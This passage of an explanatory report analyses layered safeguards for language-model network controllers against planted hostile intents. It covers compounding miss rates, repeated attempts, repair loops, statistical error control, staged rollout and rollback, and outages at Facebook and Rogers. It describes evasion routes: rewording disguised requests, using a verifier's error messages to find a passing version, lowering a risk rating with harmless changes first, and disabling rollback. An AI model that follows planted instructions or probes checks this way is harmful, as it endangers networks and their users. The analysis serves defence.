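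The difference arises because the model removes most of the crude attacks but few of the disguised ones. Four fifths of the attacks that reach the evaluator are disguised, so it misses 32.5% of the attacks it receives (1.30 of 4) rather than 10%. The verifier then misses about 25% of the attacks that reach it rather than 5%.

An operator can avoid the mistake by running the layers in order during a test and counting each layer's misses only on the attacks that reach it. A layer's miss rate on those attacks can be much higher than the share of all attacks that succeed. In *NetInjectBench*, 10% of attacks ended in an unsafe action with the judge in place, but the published counts imply that the judge missed at least 40% of the unsafe proposals it received.

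### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The metadata gate in *NetInjectBench* had no failures in 240 cases, which puts an upper bound of 1.58% on its failure rate. With p = 1.58% and k = 100, the formula gives about 80%, so an attacker with 100 attempts might seem likely to break the gate.

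That conclusion doesn't follow, because the gate is deterministic. If it refuses a proposal once, it will refuse 99 identical copies as long as the approval records stay the same. The 1.58% expresses uncertainty about how many different proposals the gate would wrongly accept. Determinism also helps an attacker who finds a proposal that passes, because that proposal will keep passing until someone changes the rule or the records.

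The formula can also mislead for language models, whose answers do vary. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If attempts were independent, eight at the first-attempt rate would be enough to reach 79%, and 200 would make success practically certain. A likely reason for the gap is that some attack scenarios succeed quickly while others fail almost every time.

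In the worked example, suppose that an attacker tries ten wordings of a disguised request for the same change, and that each wording has an independent 32% chance of passing both the model and the evaluator (0.8 × 0.4). The chance that at least one wording passes both would be 98%. However, the verifier receives the same proposal each time, and there is a 75% chance that it would refuse that proposal every time. The attacker's chance of success is therefore about 24% (0.25 × 0.98), compared with 8% for a single attempt. If the verifier's verdicts were also independent, the chance would be 57%.

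Even with this limit, four such attackers a year would succeed about once between them, three times as often as if each made a single attempt. The limit no longer holds if they can change the proposal as well as its wording.

### Repair loops

Some controllers automatically revise a proposal after the verifier rejects it. In the repair loop of Li's satellite system, for example, the model gets the verifier's error message and up to three more attempts, so a hostile request has up to four chances to pass.

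If each proposal had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of four would pass is 18.5%. The true figure could be higher, because an error message identifies the rule that the proposal broke. A model acting on planted instructions could use this to find a version that passes.

Two designs for mobile radio networks replace a bad output instead of having the model repair it. He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-RAN*, check the model's output against a fixed format and hard limits on resources. If the output fails, their software substitutes a conservative default and records the rejection. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Open RAN*, describe a controller, A1GENT, that uses a simple formula when the model's answer is late or invalid.

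An operator who wants to keep a repair loop could limit it to formatting errors and end the request as soon as a proposal fails an authorisation or safety check. The logs should also include the rejected versions, because a request that passed on its fourth attempt deserves closer review than one that passed on its first.

### Controlling the error rate while the system runs

Miss rates can change after testing, for example when an operator retrains the model. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, propose a statistical method for limiting the error rate among the outputs a system releases. The method is meant for a language model that one organisation runs and regularly retrains, such as a hospital's question-answering assistant. A deterministic verifier passes or fails each output, and a contract limits failures to, say, 5% of released outputs.

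The software gives each output a confidence score based on how often five sampled answers to the same question agree. It releases the output if the score passes a threshold. The method has to find a threshold that keeps failures below 5% while withholding as few outputs as possible.

It does this by placing a running bet on each of 15 possible thresholds. Each bet starts with a balance of 1 and wins when the outputs that the threshold would release fail less than 5% of the time. Khosravi and Huo adjust the stake as results come in, but a fixed stake of 0.5 shows how the bet works:

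- If the output passes, multiply the balance by 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.025.
- If it fails, multiply the balance by 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525.

At a true failure rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1, so on average the bet breaks even, and at a higher failure rate it loses. A large balance is therefore evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. By Ville's inequality, if the failure rate is always 5% or more, the chance that the balance ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

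Because the inequality covers every moment, the operator can check the balance at any time without weakening the result. Reaching a balance of 20 would take 122 passes in a row at this stake, and a single failure would cancel about 26 passes. The method requires a higher balance when it tests 15 thresholds, since one might qualify by luck. It then uses the most permissive threshold that has qualified, and releases nothing until one does.

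The theorem states that, with high probability, the share of released outputs that fail verification never exceeds the limit by more than a stated margin. The margin shrinks as the system releases more outputs, if the failure rate is stable. The theorem also assumes that the model changes only between decisions, and that a looser threshold never lets in a group of outputs with a lower failure rate. An attacker could break this last assumption with requests that the model answers confidently but wrongly.

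Khosravi and Huo tested the method on medical, legal, financial, mathematical and scientific questions, but not on networks. The failure rate stayed within the limit in all 480 runs of the main test. The method released about 53% of outputs on average at the limits they chose for their headline comparison. In 16 other tests, with the questions in deliberately unfavourable orders, the method again stayed within the limit, but it released nothing in nine of them. A network controller that released nothing under attack would leave engineers to make every change by hand.

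The method counts an output as an error only if the verifier fails it, so the guarantee doesn't cover harmful changes that pass. If the verifier failed 5% of the changes a controller applied, and another 2% were harmful but passed, the certificate would be correct but would not include that 2%. Khosravi and Huo acknowledge that harms outside the verifier's scope need other safeguards. The certified limit also gives every failure the same weight, whether it slows one link or disconnects a country.

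The method uses an output's confidence score to determine whether to release it, and uses the verdict on that output only to update the bets. A controller that can run its verifier before every change can simply refuse any change that fails. The statistical method might be more useful when the check is too slow to run before each change, as with a detailed simulation, although its basic version needs each verdict before the next decision.

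### Two outages that checks failed to prevent

The average damage D can depend heavily on a few very large losses. Two outages show how much damage one accepted change can do, although neither involved an attacker or a language model.

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance on Facebook's backbone, the network that links its data centres, engineers issued a command to assess its available capacity. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead. Facebook had an audit tool to stop such mistakes, but a bug in the tool let the command through (Facebook, 2021).

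A second safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, stop advertising their location to the internet if they lose contact with the data centres. This makes sense when one site has a fault, but the whole backbone was down, so all the servers became unreachable and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook.

The engineers had also lost remote access to the data centres, including through their backup route, and many of their internal repair tools depended on the failed name servers. They had to travel to the sites, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. Johnny Young, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Communications of the ACM, found it alarming that the audit tool could be a single point of failure.

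The Rogers outage in Canada began early on 8 July 2022 and lasted about 26 hours. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not reach emergency services. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which Canada's telecommunications regulator published, traces the outage to staff who deleted a filter while tidying up router configurations. The filter had limited how much routing information reached the core routers, which had no overload limit of their own and crashed within minutes.

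The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk-assessment algorithm rated this change as low risk because earlier phases had gone well. That rating exempted the change from extra scrutiny, higher-level approval and laboratory testing. Rogers also audited the parameters of its changes, but the audit missed the error.

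The exemption is an extreme case of shared failure, because one wrong rating removed the extra scrutiny, the approval and the laboratory test. Multiplying the miss rates of those three checks would have badly underestimated the risk. A network controller that requires human approval only for changes it rates as risky has the same weakness, so its risk rating needs as much protection as the verifier. If past successes lower the risk rating, an attacker could submit several harmless changes before the harmful one.

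Rare disasters on this scale can add considerably to the risk in the worked example. Twelve million customers without service for 26 hours would be 312 million customer-hours. This is an upper estimate for that number of customers, because Rogers restored service gradually. Suppose that each customer-hour costs $1, another invented figure, and that one successful attack in 1,000 does this much damage. These attacks would add about $100,000 a year (0.32 × 0.001 × $312 million) to the original estimate of $160,000. An operator who had never seen such a disaster would therefore miss more than a third of the total.

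### Limiting the damage of an accepted change

An operator can reduce the damage by limiting how much of the network a bad change affects and how long it lasts. A rough formula is:

damage = share of the network affected × hourly cost of a full outage × hours until recovery

The $500,000 loss in the worked example could come from a change that disables a tenth of the network for five hours, if a full outage costs $1 million an hour. If the operator had first applied the change to 1% of the network and reversed it within an hour, the loss would have been $10,000. Staging reduces the loss this much only if the harm is visible in the first stage and can be reversed. For example, an attacker who routes traffic through a tapped link keeps whatever they copied before the rollback.

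**Human approval.** Zhang and colleagues distinguish systems that only give advice, systems that need a person's approval, and systems that can act alone within an authorised scope. Approval adds another layer to the risk formula, and its miss rate also depends on which attacks reach the reviewer. In the worked example with shared errors, every attack that gets past the automated checks to a human reviewer is disguised, and one arrives about every three years among many legitimate changes. A reviewer's success rate in a short exercise with obvious attacks would be weak evidence of how well they would do this job. After the Rogers outage, Xona Partners recommended that audits of configuration changes involve several teams and, for critical infrastructure, the equipment vendors.

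*From RAN Control to Agentic Intelligence* (Aroua, Aravanis and colleagues, 2026) describes E-ARC, a system for saving energy in mobile networks. E-ARC tries out settings on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network kept up to date with measurements, before it applies them. A quick simulator takes seconds to minutes to test a batch of settings, and a more realistic twin takes a few minutes per scenario. Several copies can run in parallel. These delays are acceptable for slow decisions, such as when to switch off spare radio capacity, but not for control loops that must respond within a second.

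In E-ARC, a language model must choose the steps, including the trial on the twin. On 50 operator intents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got the whole sequence right 85% to 95% of the time, and local models with about 8 billion parameters did so 40% to 55% of the time. Any wrong step made the whole answer count as wrong, so these figures do not show how often a model skipped the trial. Aroua and colleagues describe no hostile intents in the set. A safer design would have ordinary code require the trial every time, so that a deceived model could not skip it.

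Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, point out that a twin can predict what an action will do but cannot determine whether the system should allow it. For example, a trial of the route over the tapped link might show excellent performance. They also warn that a decision can become invalid after approval because another controller has changed the same network. They propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and watching for changes that would undermine them, but they have not tested the idea.

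**Small steps.** The controller in *Agentic AI-RAN* commits changes a little at a time. Before each step, a gate checks six things:

- the predicted risk of breaking a service agreement
- the uncertainty of that prediction
- the computing and signalling resources already used
- the consistency of the explanation for the change
- the number of cells or blocks of radio capacity affected
- the rate of recent changes

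If any checked value is outside its limit, the controller takes a smaller step, waits or rolls back. It also relies less on its digital twin when the twin's predictions differ too much from live measurements.

He and colleagues tested the controller in a simulated network of 12 cells and 20 users, and none of their simulations included an attacker. Removing the gate increased energy use, signalling and the number of actions more than removing any other component, because large steps caused side effects that later actions had to correct. Removing the digital twin made a moderate difference on average and a larger one in rare events such as sudden crowds. The published chart rescales every measure from 0 for the best version to 1 for the worst, so readers cannot tell whether the differences were large in absolute terms. The paper discusses the safeguards' drawbacks mostly in qualitative terms.

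A1GENT limits both the size and the speed of its changes. One setting, which makes phones more or less likely to move to a neighbouring cell, must stay between −6 and 6 decibels. The largest step the paper gives is 1.5 decibels, so moving this setting from zero to either limit takes at least four steps, with a waiting period between them. This gives monitoring software or an engineer some time to react. The part of the system that fine-tunes settings can also give a change an expiry time, after which the old value returns.

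In a simulated emergency, A1GENT raised download speeds at the 10th percentile from 0.280 to 0.336 megabits per second and cut them at the 90th percentile from 2.230 to 1.080. These results measure how fairly it shared capacity. Li and colleagues did not run A1GENT without its limits, so they have no estimate of how much harm the limits prevented.

The routers involved in the Rogers case had no automatic rollback, which restores a router's previous configuration unless the engineer confirms a change within a set time. An engineer who loses access because of a bad change can't confirm it, so the router undoes it without needing a connection. Xona Partners could not tell whether automatic rollback would have helped.

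Rogers engineers had made several changes in the same maintenance window and at first did not know which to reverse. They could not see the failed routers' error logs, and it took them about 14 hours to find the cause. Their management network depended on the core that had failed, and many staff relied on Rogers phones to contact one another. Rogers has since built a separate management network.

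A language model that controls a network can make many changes before anyone notices a fault. The rollback system needs its own connection to the devices and a record that links each change to the instruction behind it. The controller's credentials should not allow it to disable the rollback system, since an attacker who can deceive the controller would have good reason to disable that system first.

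### The numbers an operator would have to guess

The most important unknown is N, the number of hostile intents that reach real networks. None of the studies described so far estimates it. A benchmark's share of attacks is a design choice, so the 80 attacks among the 130 scenarios in *NetInjectBench* are not evidence of how common attacks are in practice. N also depends on the defence, because attackers are likely to try more often once they learn that a controller is easy to deceive.

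An operator could use its own records to estimate an upper limit on the share of intents that are hostile, but the limit would be loose. If reviewers examined 10,000 past intents and found none that were hostile, the Wilson upper bound would be about 0.038%, or up to 38 hostile intents a year on a network that receives 100,000. Reviewers might also miss disguised attacks, and intents that staff typed before the controller existed may not resemble those that attackers would send to it.

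The miss rates of the later layers are nearly as uncertain. The studies rarely report how each layer performs on the attacks that pass the one before it, and none follows the same attacks through a model, an evaluator, a verifier and a human reviewer on a working network. They also lack data on how many times a real attacker would try and how much more damage the worst successful attack would do than a typical one.

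Without a value for N, an operator can still calculate the risk per attack. In the worked example with shared errors and single attempts, each attack has a 1.6% chance of success and an expected cost of $8,000. An operator willing to accept an expected loss of $40,000 a year could tolerate five attacks. If 50 attacks a year seems plausible, the operator would have to cut the chance of success or the damage by 90%, or stop the controller from making its most dangerous changes without a person involved.
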